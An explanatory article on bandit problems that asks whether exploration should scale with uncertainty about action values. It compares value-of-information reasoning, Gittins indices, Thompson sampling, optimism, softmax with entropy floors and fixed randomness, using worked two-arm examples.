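# Should exploration scale with uncertainty about action values? Entropy floors, Thompson sampling and optimism in bandit problems

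## Bandit problems, uncertain action values and the entropy of a policy

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know, and each choice reveals only the reward of the chosen action. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds can find the best one only by playing, which means spending coins on poor ones. Clinical trials pose a similar problem, because some patients get the worse treatment while researchers learn which is better. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling, one method for solving bandit problems, to a 1933 proposal about such trials.

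Whether an agent should try more actions, and perhaps choose more randomly, when it is unsure of their values, and do less of both as it learns, depends on what "unsure", "try" and "randomly" mean, and these three ideas are easy to confuse.

### A route to work

Choosing how to get to work is a bandit problem. Each route is an action, or "arm", and the reward is a quick and tolerable journey. Someone who takes the train learns nothing that morning about the bus.

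In February 2014 a strike on the London Underground forced some commuters to try other routes. Over two days, 171 of the network's 270 stations closed for at least some of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used electronic travel card data to follow commuters before, during and after the strike. They selected people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days beforehand, and compared those who left their usual route during the strike with those who did not. A week after normal service returned, the share who had switched to a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route. When they instead grouped commuters by whether their usual station had closed, the difference was 2.6 points, which they think is too low because this method counts some disrupted commuters as undisrupted.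 Some commuters had presumably found a route they liked better that had been available to them before the strike.

They could not have learned this from a map, because a traveller has to make the trip to find out how crowded a line is at a given hour or how pleasant the walk is at the far end. The average saving was about 20 seconds on a journey of 32 minutes, but it recurs every working day. According to a summary from the University of Cambridge, the researchers calculated that the time saved in the long run outweighed the time lost in the strike.

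Bandit problems are difficult because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock each morning. In the evening the investor can look up how every other stock did, so they never have to buy one just to find out. The commuter can't look up how the other options would have turned out. In the basic version of the problem, each reward is drawn independently from the chosen arm's fixed distribution, which is only roughly true of real commutes.

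### Values, beliefs and losses

The *action value* is the true average reward of an action (or the expected total of future reward, where choices have later consequences). *Reward noise* is the scatter of single rewards around that average. For example, a route that takes 32 minutes on average may take 28 one day and 40 the next. Taking the route more often does not reduce this scatter, but it does reduce the agent's doubt about the average. The *posterior* expresses this doubt as a probability distribution over the action value, given the agent's initial beliefs (the prior) and the data so far. *Posterior variance* is the variance of that distribution, and its square root is the posterior standard deviation.

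An example from Russo and colleagues distinguishes noise in outcomes from uncertainty about an action's value. Each action either succeeds or fails. The agent has tried one action a thousand times, with 400 successes, and another five times, with two successes. It estimates the chance of success at about 0.4 for both, so single outcomes are about equally noisy, but the posterior for the action with five trials is roughly ten times as wide.

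The *gap* of an action is the best action's value minus that action's value. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent picks each action at a given moment. *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) defines a learning algorithm as a mapping from all past actions and rewards to a policy, from which the agent draws its next action.

*Regret* measures how well the agent does over T rounds:

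regret = T × (value of the best action) − (sum of the values of the actions chosen)

Equivalently, each action contributes its gap multiplied by the number of times the agent chose it. The formula uses true values, so an agent cannot calculate its own regret while it is still working on the problem. An agent can also have low regret through luck, as when a commuter never leaves the first route and it happens to be the best. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues, 2023) studies *Bayes regret*, which addresses this by averaging regret over all the problems possible under the prior, weighted by their probability.

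### One known arm and one uncertain arm

A two-armed bandit is enough to show how the main positions differ. The agent knows that arm A has a mean reward of 1.0, so it learns nothing from trying A again. Its posterior for arm B's mean reward is normal with mean 0.8 and standard deviation s, where s is either 0.5 or 0.1. Reward noise has standard deviation 1.

Arm B's estimated value is 0.2 lower than arm A's for both values of s, so a greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the higher estimate, would choose A every time. The two versions differ in how uncertain the estimate of B is. B is the better arm only if its true value is more than 0.2 above its posterior mean, which is 0.4 posterior standard deviations when s is 0.5 and two when s is 0.1.

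Both kinds of mistake increase regret. If arm B is worth 0.8, ten trials of it add 2 to the regret. If it is worth 1.3, an agent that stays with arm A for a hundred rounds has a regret of 30 and never learns that B is better. The difference between the two versions hardly shows in the rewards themselves because the noise is much larger. The next reward from B has a standard deviation of 1.12 in the wide case and 1.005 in the narrow one.

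### How trials shrink the posterior

With normal distributions and a known noise variance v, the arithmetic of learning is simple. It is easiest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Atsidakou and colleagues give the standard result, here for an arm with prior mean m and prior variance s², after n trials:

posterior precision = 1/s² + n/v

posterior mean = (m/s² + (sum of the n rewards)/v) / (posterior precision)

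So each trial adds 1/v to the precision, whatever the reward is. A surprising reward moves the mean further than an expected one, but the variance shrinks by the same amount either way, so the agent can calculate beforehand how uncertain it will be after any number of trials. For arm B, with v = 1, the variance shrinks as follows.

| Trials of arm B | Variance, from s = 0.5 | Standard deviation | Variance, from s = 0.1 | Standard deviation |
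|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.500 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.447 | 0.0099 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.0714 | 0.267 | 0.0091 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.0096 | 0.098 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |

The first trial removes a fifth of the variance in the wide case (s = 0.5) and about one per cent in the narrow case (s = 0.1). A first reward of 1.3 lifts the estimate of arm B from 0.8 to 0.9 in the wide case, but only to about 0.805 in the narrow one. An agent that starts with s at 0.5 needs 96 trials to bring it down to 0.1, so the narrow case can also describe that agent after those trials, provided the rewards have left its estimate at 0.8.

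As the number of trials grows, the prior matters less and the posterior standard deviation approaches the square root of v/n, the standard error of an average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, derives the corresponding formula for an uninformative prior. Once the prior has little effect, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many trials. These results assume that the noise variance is known and that the arm's value does not change.

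### Measuring the randomness of a choice

*Policy entropy* measures how random an agent's choice of action is. It equals minus the sum of p ln p over all actions, where p is the probability that the policy gives an action and ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the agent is certain to pick one action and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the agent is equally likely to pick any of K actions.

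A common random policy is the *softmax policy*, or Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(estimated value / temperature). A high *temperature* gives nearly even choices, and the policy becomes greedy as the temperature falls towards zero. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same rule with a learning rate, which is one divided by the temperature. The table gives the entropy of four policies for arms A and B, and the temperature at which softmax produces each policy from the estimates 1.0 and 0.8.

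| Chance of arm A / arm B | Policy entropy | Softmax temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | infinite |
| 90 / 10 | 0.325 | 0.091 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | zero (the limit) |

The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. At temperature 1, the agent would still take arm B 45 per cent of the time, because the difference of 0.2 between the arms is small relative to the temperature. If the rewards were in pence rather than pounds, the temperature would have to be 100 times higher to keep the policy the same.

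The softmax formula does not include s, so at any given temperature, arm B gets the same share of choices whether the agent has barely tried it or knows it well. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider it a crucial shortcoming that the rule does not account for the uncertainty of the estimates. An agent can compensate only by adjusting the temperature from outside the formula.

An *entropy floor* is a lower bound on a policy's entropy, and a *probability floor* is a minimum probability for every action. With more than two arms, these requirements differ. For example, a policy that selects three arms with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has an entropy of 0.693 nats but never selects the third arm, while an 80/10/10 policy has a lower entropy, 0.639 nats, but selects all three.

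### Three questions in one word

"Exploration" can mean how often an agent takes an action that currently looks worse, or how random its choice is at a given moment. Either can occur without the other. An agent that takes arm B every tenth round on a fixed schedule tries it as often as an agent with a 90/10 policy does on average, yet its policy entropy is zero in every round. The simplest method in Slivkins's textbook also follows a schedule, trying every arm a fixed number of times and then staying with whichever has the best average. Conversely, an agent that tosses a coin between two arms it knows to be equally good has the highest entropy possible with two arms, but it learns nothing and never takes an action that looks worse.

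With three or more arms, the agent must also choose which of the others to try. Suppose the earlier two actions, one with 400 successes in a thousand trials and the other with two in five, are joined by a third, the current favourite, with 600 in a thousand. An agent that gives the favourite 90 per cent of its choices can give the other 10 per cent to either of the remaining actions. The policy entropy is 0.325 either way, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which action each belongs to. But the action with 400 successes is almost certainly worse than the favourite, while the one tried only five times may be better.

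Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) uses "random exploration" to mean sometimes taking the lower-valued option by chance, and "directed exploration" to mean leaning towards the option whose value is more uncertain. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that distinguishes the two. Its 31 subjects chose repeatedly between two options. A "safe" option always paid the same amount within a block of trials, and a "risky" one paid amounts that varied around a fixed average. When one option was safe and the other risky, much as with arms A and B, people favoured the risky one even at equal values. When both were risky, their choices followed the difference in value less closely than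 when both were safe, although this second effect was weak in so small a sample (p = 0.07).

So there are three questions about arm B. Should it get more trials when s is 0.5 than when s is 0.1? Should the choice between A and B also be more random when s is 0.5? And if there were an arm C, should the trial go to whichever of B and C has the wider posterior?

There are five main answers. *Experimenting for the value of information* means taking arm B only while a trial is expected to add more reward through better future choices than it gives up now. *A fixed level of randomness* means holding the policy entropy, or the chance of a random pick, constant whatever the value of s. *Thompson sampling* means choosing each arm with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. *Optimism* means adding to each estimate an exploration bonus that grows with its uncertainty, then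 choosing the arm with the highest total, without any randomness. *A variance-based entropy floor* means setting a minimum policy entropy that falls as the posterior variance falls.

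## Experiment only while the result could change a choice

A trial of arm B brings one reward now and one new piece of data. For an agent that cares only about reward, the data are useful only if they could change a later choice. If no result could do that, the agent gives up 0.2 in expected reward and gains nothing. A commuter in the last week of a job has little reason to test the bus, however unsure they are about the journey time, because few trips remain on which to use the result. The value of the data is therefore the extra reward from better later choices. An agent that also rewards itself for being uncertain, or for choosing at random, gives up more reward than the information brings back.

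Economists call this gain the instrumental value of information. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) states that information has no instrumental value if it does not affect a choice. In De Lara and Gossner's (2019) geometric treatment, each action is optimal over some region of possible beliefs, so a result can have value only if it might move the agent's beliefs out of the region where its present choice is best.

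### The price of a perfect answer

Suppose that the agent could learn the true value of every action before choosing. It would take whichever was best, and its expected reward would be the average, over its posterior, of the largest action value. Without that knowledge it takes the action with the highest posterior mean. The difference is the value of perfect information, for each round in which the agent can use the answer:

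value of perfect information = E[largest action value] − largest posterior mean

The value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero when the posterior is a single point, since there is nothing left to learn, and also when one action is best under every possibility in the posterior. Suppose the agent thinks arm B's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. That posterior has a standard deviation of 0.115, wider than the narrow case in the running example, yet learning B's exact value would be worthless, because arm A's value of 1.0 is higher than anything in that range.

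A normal posterior has no end points, so for the real arm B the value is always above zero, though it can be minute. The agent gains only if B's true value exceeds 1.0, and then it gains the excess. With d for the shortfall of 0.2 in B's estimate, and φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the average gain is

s × φ(d/s) − d × (1 − Φ(d/s))

When s is 0.5, B has a 34 per cent chance of being the better arm, and perfect information is worth about 0.115 per later round. When s is 0.1, the chance is 2.3 per cent and the value is 0.00085. Cutting the standard deviation to a fifth therefore cuts the value of perfect information by a factor of about 135. On this account, experimentation should fall much more than proportionally as uncertainty falls, and the gap between the arms matters as much as the width of the posterior.

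These figures are enough to rule out experimenting in some cases. If a single trial of B gave up the usual 0.2 in reward but revealed B's value exactly, the expected gain would make up for the loss within two rounds in the wide case and after about 235 in the narrow one. No real trial can reveal more. So an agent in the narrow case with fewer than 235 rounds left should never try B, whatever its plan of experiments.

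### One trial or three hundred

Real trials are noisy, and what matters is how far the result could move the agent's estimate. Before a batch of n trials, the agent can work out the standard deviation of the estimate that it will hold afterwards:

spread of the future estimate = √(present posterior variance − posterior variance after n trials)

Replacing s with this spread in the formula above gives the batch's gain per later round. For a single trial in the wide case, the spread is 0.224. The estimate of B rises above 1.0 only if the reward exceeds 1.8, which has about a 19 per cent chance of happening, and the expected gain is 0.023 per later round. The trial gives up 0.2 in expected reward, so it is worth running only if about nine or more rounds remain after it.

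In the narrow case, the same trial is almost worthless. It would change the agent's choice only if the reward were above 21, which is 20 standard deviations above what the agent expects. The table shows the calculation for batches whose size the agent fixes in advance.

| Trials of arm B | Expected cost | Gain per later round, s = 0.5 | Later rounds needed to pay | Gain per later round, s = 0.1 | Later rounds needed to pay |
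|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.023 | 9 | 2 × 10⁻⁹³ | 10⁹² |
| 10 | 2 | 0.087 | 23 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 20 | 0.112 | 180 | 0.00005 | 410,000 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.114 | 530 | 0.00031 | 195,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.115 | 1,740 | 0.00062 | 320,000 |

In the wide case each extra trial adds less than the one before, as one would expect. The narrow case looks quite different. The first ten trials buy nothing, the next few hundred buy most of what there is to buy, and a batch of about 300 is the one that pays soonest, over roughly 200,000 rounds. (An agent free to abandon the batch when early results are poor needs fewer rounds than this, since it saves part of the cost.)

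This is a problem for the most natural way to apply the idea. The *knowledge gradient* is the expected rise in the agent's best estimate from one more trial of an arm. A rule built on it multiplies that rise by the number of later rounds, adds the product to the arm's estimated value and picks the arm with the highest total. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2026), in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, class it with the many rules that add a "learning premium" to an arm's expected reward. With 20 rounds to come, B scores 0.8 + 20 × 0.023, or about 1.25, in the wide case, and the agent tries it. In the narrow case, B scores 0.8 for any realistic number of later rounds. Even with a million rounds ahead, the agent would never begin the 300 trials it ought to make, because it values each trial as though it could learn nothing from later ones.

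Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, analysed this difficulty for an agent that makes a fixed number of measurements and then picks one alternative. The value of information in this setting is not concave, so the marginal return to measuring can rise before it falls. As a result, when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure all of them equally.

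To see why, suppose an agent has 100 alternatives, each with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, and a budget of 100 measurements whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. If it measures every alternative once and picks the best estimate, it can expect a value of about 0.25. If it picks five at random and measures each 20 times, it can expect about 0.48, even though it has learned nothing about the other 95. All 100 posteriors were equally wide at the start, so a rule that allocates trials by width would have spread them evenly. Frazier and Powell show that returns diminish once the agent has measured every alternative often enough, and they propose a sequential method for the region where returns are still rising.

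The economists Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that a very small amount of information usually has no marginal value. A weak signal barely moves the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't change the choice unless the agent was already almost indifferent. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* shows that if the value starts out flat, its returns must increase somewhere unless the information is useless, because free information is never harmful. The result depends on how one measures an amount of information, and Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure makes the value concave throughout. That measure is of limited help to a bandit agent, which gives up reward on each exploratory trial and so has to measure information in trials.

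### A fair tax on each arm

The way out of one-trial-at-a-time thinking is to value an arm together with the freedom to stop playing it. Suppose that the agent must pay a tax for every play of arm B and may retire for good, with a reward of zero, whenever it likes after the first play. If the tax is low, B is worth playing. If it is very high, B is not worth playing even once. The largest tax at which the agent would still agree to start is the arm's *Gittins index*. Written out, with γ for the discount factor (a reward one round later counts γ times as much), it is the largest tax for which some stopping rule makes

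E[sum over the rounds played of γᵗ × (value of the arm − tax)]

zero or more. The index is never below the posterior mean, since the agent could play once and leave. It is usually higher, because the agent can keep a good arm and drop a bad one. That excess is the value of the information, for the best possible plan of trials and not just for the next one.

With one known and one unknown arm, the agent should play the unknown arm for as long as its index exceeds the known arm's reward, and then switch to the known arm for the rest of the problem. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits this result to Bradt and colleagues in 1956. In the running example, a discount factor of 0.9 makes all later rounds together count as much as nine undiscounted ones. In the wide case, 9 × 0.0227 is 0.204, just more than the 0.2 of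 reward that a trial gives up, so B's index is above 1.0 and the agent tries it. In the narrow case, even with a discount factor of 0.99, learning B's value exactly would add only 99 × 0.00085, or 0.084, so B's index is below 1.0 and the agent stays with A.

Gittins extended this to any number of independent arms in the 1970s. If the agent discounts geometrically and the problem goes on forever, always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. The agent can therefore solve one stopping problem for each arm instead of a single planning problem that is too large to solve directly.

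The tax also gives a short explanation of why this works. Suppose a casino charges the fair tax for each arm and lowers it whenever the player would otherwise walk away from that arm. No policy's expected reward can then exceed the taxes it expects to pay. Taxes on an arm only go down, so a player who always takes the highest-taxed arm pays the largest possible discounted total. That player also never abandons an arm while it is still worth more than its tax, and so breaks even in expectation. Its expected reward is therefore the largest that any policy could earn.

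Lattimore notes that the index rule is optimal only under geometric discounting, except in special cases such as a single unknown arm. If the agent has a fixed number of rounds and two or more unknown arms, the rule is only a good approximation. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, nonetheless reports strong results from the index in harder problems, including job scheduling and Bayesian optimisation (searching for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money).

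*Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments* (Adusumilli, 2021) approximates the optimal policy for problems with a fixed number of rounds by solving a differential equation numerically. In these calculations, the Bayes regret of Thompson sampling is often twice that of the optimal policy. The optimal policy is generically deterministic, meaning that it makes a definite choice in every state, so its policy entropy is zero however much it experiments.

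### What the index looks like to a patient agent

The index is an exact answer but not a transparent one, as each arm's figure comes out of its own stopping problem. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, found a simple form for it when rewards and beliefs are normal and the agent is very patient. As the discount factor γ approaches 1,

Gittins index = posterior mean + Φ⁻¹(γ) × posterior standard deviation + an error that shrinks to zero

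Here Φ⁻¹(γ) is the normal quantile, meaning that a share γ of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(γ) standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.28 for γ = 0.9 and 2.33 for γ = 0.99. A patient agent that maximizes only reward therefore behaves almost as if it added a bonus for uncertainty, which upper confidence bound methods add by design.

The proof shows that the index lies between the fair taxes of two imaginary agents. It is enough to consider an arm with a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the bounds for other normal arms follow by rescaling.

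One of the two agents is luckier than the real one: a single play shows it the arm's true value. After that play it either stays for ever, if the value is above the tax, or retires at once. Its fair tax solves

tax = γ/(1 − γ) × E[max(value − tax, 0)]

The left side is the loss on the first play, and the right side is the expected gain from all later plays. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a large tax falls roughly like exp(−tax²/2), so even a much more patient agent will accept only a slightly higher tax. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches √(2 ln(1/(1 − γ))). The real agent has worse information than this one, so its fair tax cannot be higher.

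The other, clumsier agent plays for a number of rounds fixed in advance, then either retires or commits to the arm for good. Russo sets the length of this trial period to the noise variance multiplied by the square of ln(1/(1 − γ)). If γ is 0.9999 and the noise variance is 1, the trial lasts 85 rounds, while the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10,000. As γ approaches 1, the trial becomes long enough to reveal the arm's value almost perfectly but remains a negligible fraction of the horizon. So this agent's fair tax is also at least √(2 ln(1/(1 − γ))), up to a vanishing error. The real agent does at least as well, and the normal quantile approaches the same expression.

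Both bounds become tight only when the discount factor is very close to 1. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the square-root expression is 4.29 and the quantile is 3.72. They differ by more than half a posterior standard deviation, which the theorem includes in its vanishing error. Noise also matters, because the proof measures it relative to the posterior variance. The clumsy agent would need about 340 trials of arm B in the wide case and about 8,500 in the narrow case, which is most of its effective future of 10,000 rounds.

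In the narrow case, the simple formula can also be wrong at moderate patience. With γ at 0.99, it puts B at 0.8 + 2.33 × 0.1, or 1.03, and recommends a trial, but the calculation with perfect information showed that the true index is below 1.0. Russo makes the general point that the Gittins index accounts for the noise and the time left, while upper confidence bounds do not and can explore wastefully when the noise is large for the length of the problem. Lattimore's results for a fixed number of rounds are consistent with this. When the noise variance is 1 and the posterior is narrow, the lower bound on the index in that setting depends on the number of rounds left multiplied by the posterior variance, which is 1 both for a hundred rounds at s = 0.1 and for four rounds at s = 0.5.

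The posterior standard deviation enters the index because, in this particular problem, it measures how much the agent can gain from a good plan of trials. The formula does not mean that the agent likes uncertainty. Cohen and Treetanthiploet call that reading misleading, since the bonus would disappear if, for instance, the agent saw arm B's reward every round without having to choose it.

### Stopping while still wrong

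The main objection is that an agent can follow the optimal policy and still settle on the wrong arm forever. Rothschild made this point in 1974 about a shop that is unsure how demand responds to price and can choose from a finite list of prices. Even if the shop prices optimally, it may never learn which price is best. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) showed more generally that discounting leads to incomplete learning in bandit problems. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) found that an optimal agent's beliefs always converge under general conditions, but not always to the truth.

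One known arm and one unknown arm are enough to produce the effect. Suppose arm B is really worth 1.3, so the agent should always choose it. The agent starts in the wide case with a discount factor of 0.9, and it rightly tries B. If the first reward is −0.25, its estimate of B drops from 0.8 to 0.59, and its posterior standard deviation drops from 0.5 to 0.447. Another trial would now give up 0.41 in expected reward. Even if that trial revealed B's value perfectly, it would add only about 0.044 per later round, or 0.39 in total after discounting, so the agent goes back to arm A.

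Once the agent switches to arm A, it never returns to B. Pulling A gives it no new information, so in the next round it has the same beliefs about B, does the same calculation and chooses A again. Adusumilli shows that the optimal policy also never returns to B when the number of rounds is fixed. If going back to B were worthwhile later, going back now would be better, because the agent would have more rounds to use what it learns.

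When B is worth 1.3, the first reward is −0.25 or lower about 6 per cent of the time, and later bad luck can also make the agent stop trying B too soon. After it stops, the agent loses 0.3 in every round. Its posterior variance for B stays at 0.2, so it remains quite uncertain about B, but by its own calculations it has no reason to try B again.

A Bayesian accepts this because the agent doesn't know that B is worth 1.3. On its evidence, there is an 18 per cent chance that B is the better arm. To find out when B is better, the agent would also have to keep trying it in the other 82 per cent of cases, and the calculations above show that the expected loss from those trials exceeds the expected gain. Any rule that guarantees that the agent will eventually find the best arm must sometimes require trials that the agent expects to reduce its total discounted reward, so it earns less on average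 over problems drawn from the prior.

This reply is sound if the agent really values later rewards so much less. But to someone who judges it by total regret, losing 0.3 per round forever is a serious failure, even if the agent discounted that loss away. Much of the dispute is therefore about the objective. As the discount factor approaches 1, the quantile in Russo's formula grows without limit, and it takes ever worse luck to make the agent abandon a good arm. Lattimore proves that with two arms, normal beliefs and rewards, a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, regret under the fully Bayesian policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Trying to maximise reward therefore does not in itself lead to large losses from incomplete learning. Incomplete learning also depends on the arms being separate. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed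 Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study arms whose rewards all depend on a single unknown number, and find that the optimal policy settles on the best arm even with discounting.

The objection is stronger when the prior is wrong. An agent that has stopped choosing arm B collects no further evidence about it, so it will never discover that it was too pessimistic at the start. The agent can guard against this with little loss. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) proved that for any loss the agent will tolerate, however small, some policy stays within that loss of the optimum and still lets the agent learn everything the data can identify. In the example above, an agent that kept choosing B in 1 per cent of rounds after its bad start would expect to lose at most 0.004 per round, and it would eventually find out that B is worth 1.3.

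## Keep a fixed amount of randomness

An agent can fix in advance how random its choices will be, either at a constant level or on a schedule, and keep to that as it learns. For example, it might choose arm B in 1 per cent of rounds whatever happens, which requires no posterior. In a simple bandit problem this wastes information, as the calculations above imply. The case for it comes from more complex problems and from aims other than total reward.

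### Fixing the chance, the temperature or the entropy

The *epsilon-greedy* rule picks the action with the best average so far with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks at random from all K actions, including the favourite. With two actions, A and B, and ε at 0.1, an agent that favours A takes it 95 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent, a policy entropy of 0.199. The rule therefore sets a probability floor of ε/K for every action. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026), for example, tests several values of ε, along with softmax at a fixed temperature.

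Epsilon-greedy explores all the lower-valued actions equally often, while softmax chooses those with higher estimated values more often. Suppose a third arm, C, has an estimated value of 0. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 chooses B and C 3.3 per cent of the time each. Softmax at a temperature of 0.2 chooses B 27 per cent of the time and C 0.5 per cent.

Part of the case for softmax is that its choices are consistent. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) checks common exploration rules against several axioms and finds that only softmax satisfies them all. One axiom requires the relative chances of two actions to stay the same when other actions are added or removed. Epsilon-greedy breaks it. While the favourite, A, is available, B and C have equal chances, but if A is removed, B becomes the favourite and gets 95 per cent. The axiom is about how choices follow from values and doesn't involve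 how sure the agent is of those values.

A schedule reduces randomness over time. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses softmax with a temperature of 1/(b × ln(n + n₀)) at step n, where b and n₀ are constants. The temperature falls as n grows, regardless of which actions the agent has tried.

*Soft actor-critic* fixes the entropy and lets the temperature vary. It is a reinforcement learning method, for problems where choices have later consequences, and researchers often use it to train robots and simulated bodies to move. In its original version, the agent maximised the expected total, over all steps, of

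reward + temperature × policy entropy

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, called this version brittle, because the right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards and a poor one can drastically reduce performance. They turned the bonus into a constraint. As *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) writes it out, the problem becomes

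maximise expected total reward, subject to average policy entropy ≥ target at every step

The average runs over the states that the agent visits, so it can act more randomly in some states than in others.

The temperature is now the constraint's multiplier, which is the rate at which expected reward falls as the entropy floor rises. For arms A and B with a floor of 0.325, the policy with the highest estimated reward is 90/10, which softmax produces at a temperature of 0.091. Raising the floor by 0.01 would lower the expected reward by about 0.091 × 0.01, or 0.0009 per round. The algorithm finds the temperature by trial, raising it when the entropy is below the target and lowering it when the entropy is above. If the difference between the estimates doubles to 0.4, the temperature doubles too and the policy stays at 90/10. The policy therefore no longer depends on whether rewards are measured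 in pounds or pence, but it still takes no account of s.

The default target entropy is usually minus the number of action dimensions, or −17 for a simulated humanoid with 17. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions. A value of −1 is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37, which is 18 per cent of a range from −1 to 1.) Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, object that this default ignores the range of the actions. If a one-dimensional action can only vary between −0.005 and 0.005, even a uniform distribution has an entropy of −4.6, so no policy can reach the target of −1 and the temperature grows towards infinity.

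### Old evidence goes out of date

A commuter who tested the bus thoroughly five years ago has little reason to trust the result today. Suppose that arm B's true value takes a small random step each round, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each round without a trial then adds 0.0025 to the variance the agent should assign to B's value, so the standard deviation s should climb from 0.1 back to 0.5 in 96 rounds. An agent that assumes fixed values will keep its calculated variance at 0.01. But if it keeps trying B at a constant rate, it will eventually notice a change, even without a model of how values change.

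That argument is a stronger objection to using a wrong posterior than to using posteriors in general. If the agent models the drift, its posterior variance rises again, and a rule that scales exploration with that variance would make it return to B. Such rules are harder to defend when uncertainty stays high but the agent has nothing useful to learn.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a bandit problem with two coins, in which heads pays a dollar. The agent knows that the first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and before each toss there is a 99 per cent chance that it is replaced with a new coin from the bag. One toss reveals which kind of coin the second is, but that information is almost always useless by the next toss.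 The best policy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents a toss. Thompson sampling picks the second coin with a probability equal to the chance that it currently lands heads, which is at least 49.5 per cent, and so earns at most 75 cents. An epsilon-greedy agent that knows how the bag works and sets ε at 0.1 would earn about 97 cents.

The difference is larger when there are many replaceable coins and only 1 per cent of them are winners. With enough of them, at least one is nearly always a winner, so Thompson sampling almost never tosses the reliable coin and earns less than 2 cents a toss. The same epsilon-greedy agent would earn about 89 cents, because exploring can never lose it more than a tenth of what is at stake.

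As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose *predictive sampling*, which draws a plausible sequence of future rewards from the agent's beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected reward given that sequence. In a stable problem, a long sequence reveals each action's average reward, so the rule is equivalent to Thompson sampling. In the coin problem, later tosses reveal almost nothing about the coin now in play, so the agent stays with the reliable one. In their simulations, predictive sampling consistently outperformed Thompson sampling and other methods for changing environments. An agent therefore has reason to keep exploring when rewards drift slowly but to stop when they drift very fast, and a constant level of randomness would suit either case only by luck.

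### An opponent who can predict the next move

In rock-paper-scissors, both players know every payoff from the start, say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. One who chooses rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent loses an average of 0.3 per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Only choosing all three with equal probability, which has an entropy of 1.099, guarantees an average score of zero, no matter how many rounds have been played.

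This is the clearest case of randomness that should not shrink as uncertainty does, but it does not support a general entropy floor, because the right mix depends on the payoffs. Suppose rock beating scissors is worth 2 and other wins are worth 1. The safe mix is then 25 per cent rock, 50 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, with an entropy of 1.040. A player who swaps the shares of rock and paper has the same entropy, but loses 0.25 per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

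Bandit theory treats problems with opponents as *nonstochastic* bandits, in which rewards need not come from fixed distributions and Thompson sampling can fail. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that softmax-like algorithms for this setting typically divide each reward by the probability of choosing the action that produced it. Theorists understand these algorithms well, but softmax on plain averages was not well understood.

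### Data that others will use

People running a clinical trial or a website test often want to move participants towards the better option as results come in, and also to estimate how much better it is. A standard way to estimate this is to weight each reward by one divided by the probability with which the agent chose that action. No weighting can help if that probability was zero, because there are no observations to weight. If it was 1 per cent, a single observation counts as a hundred, so one unusual result can distort the estimate.

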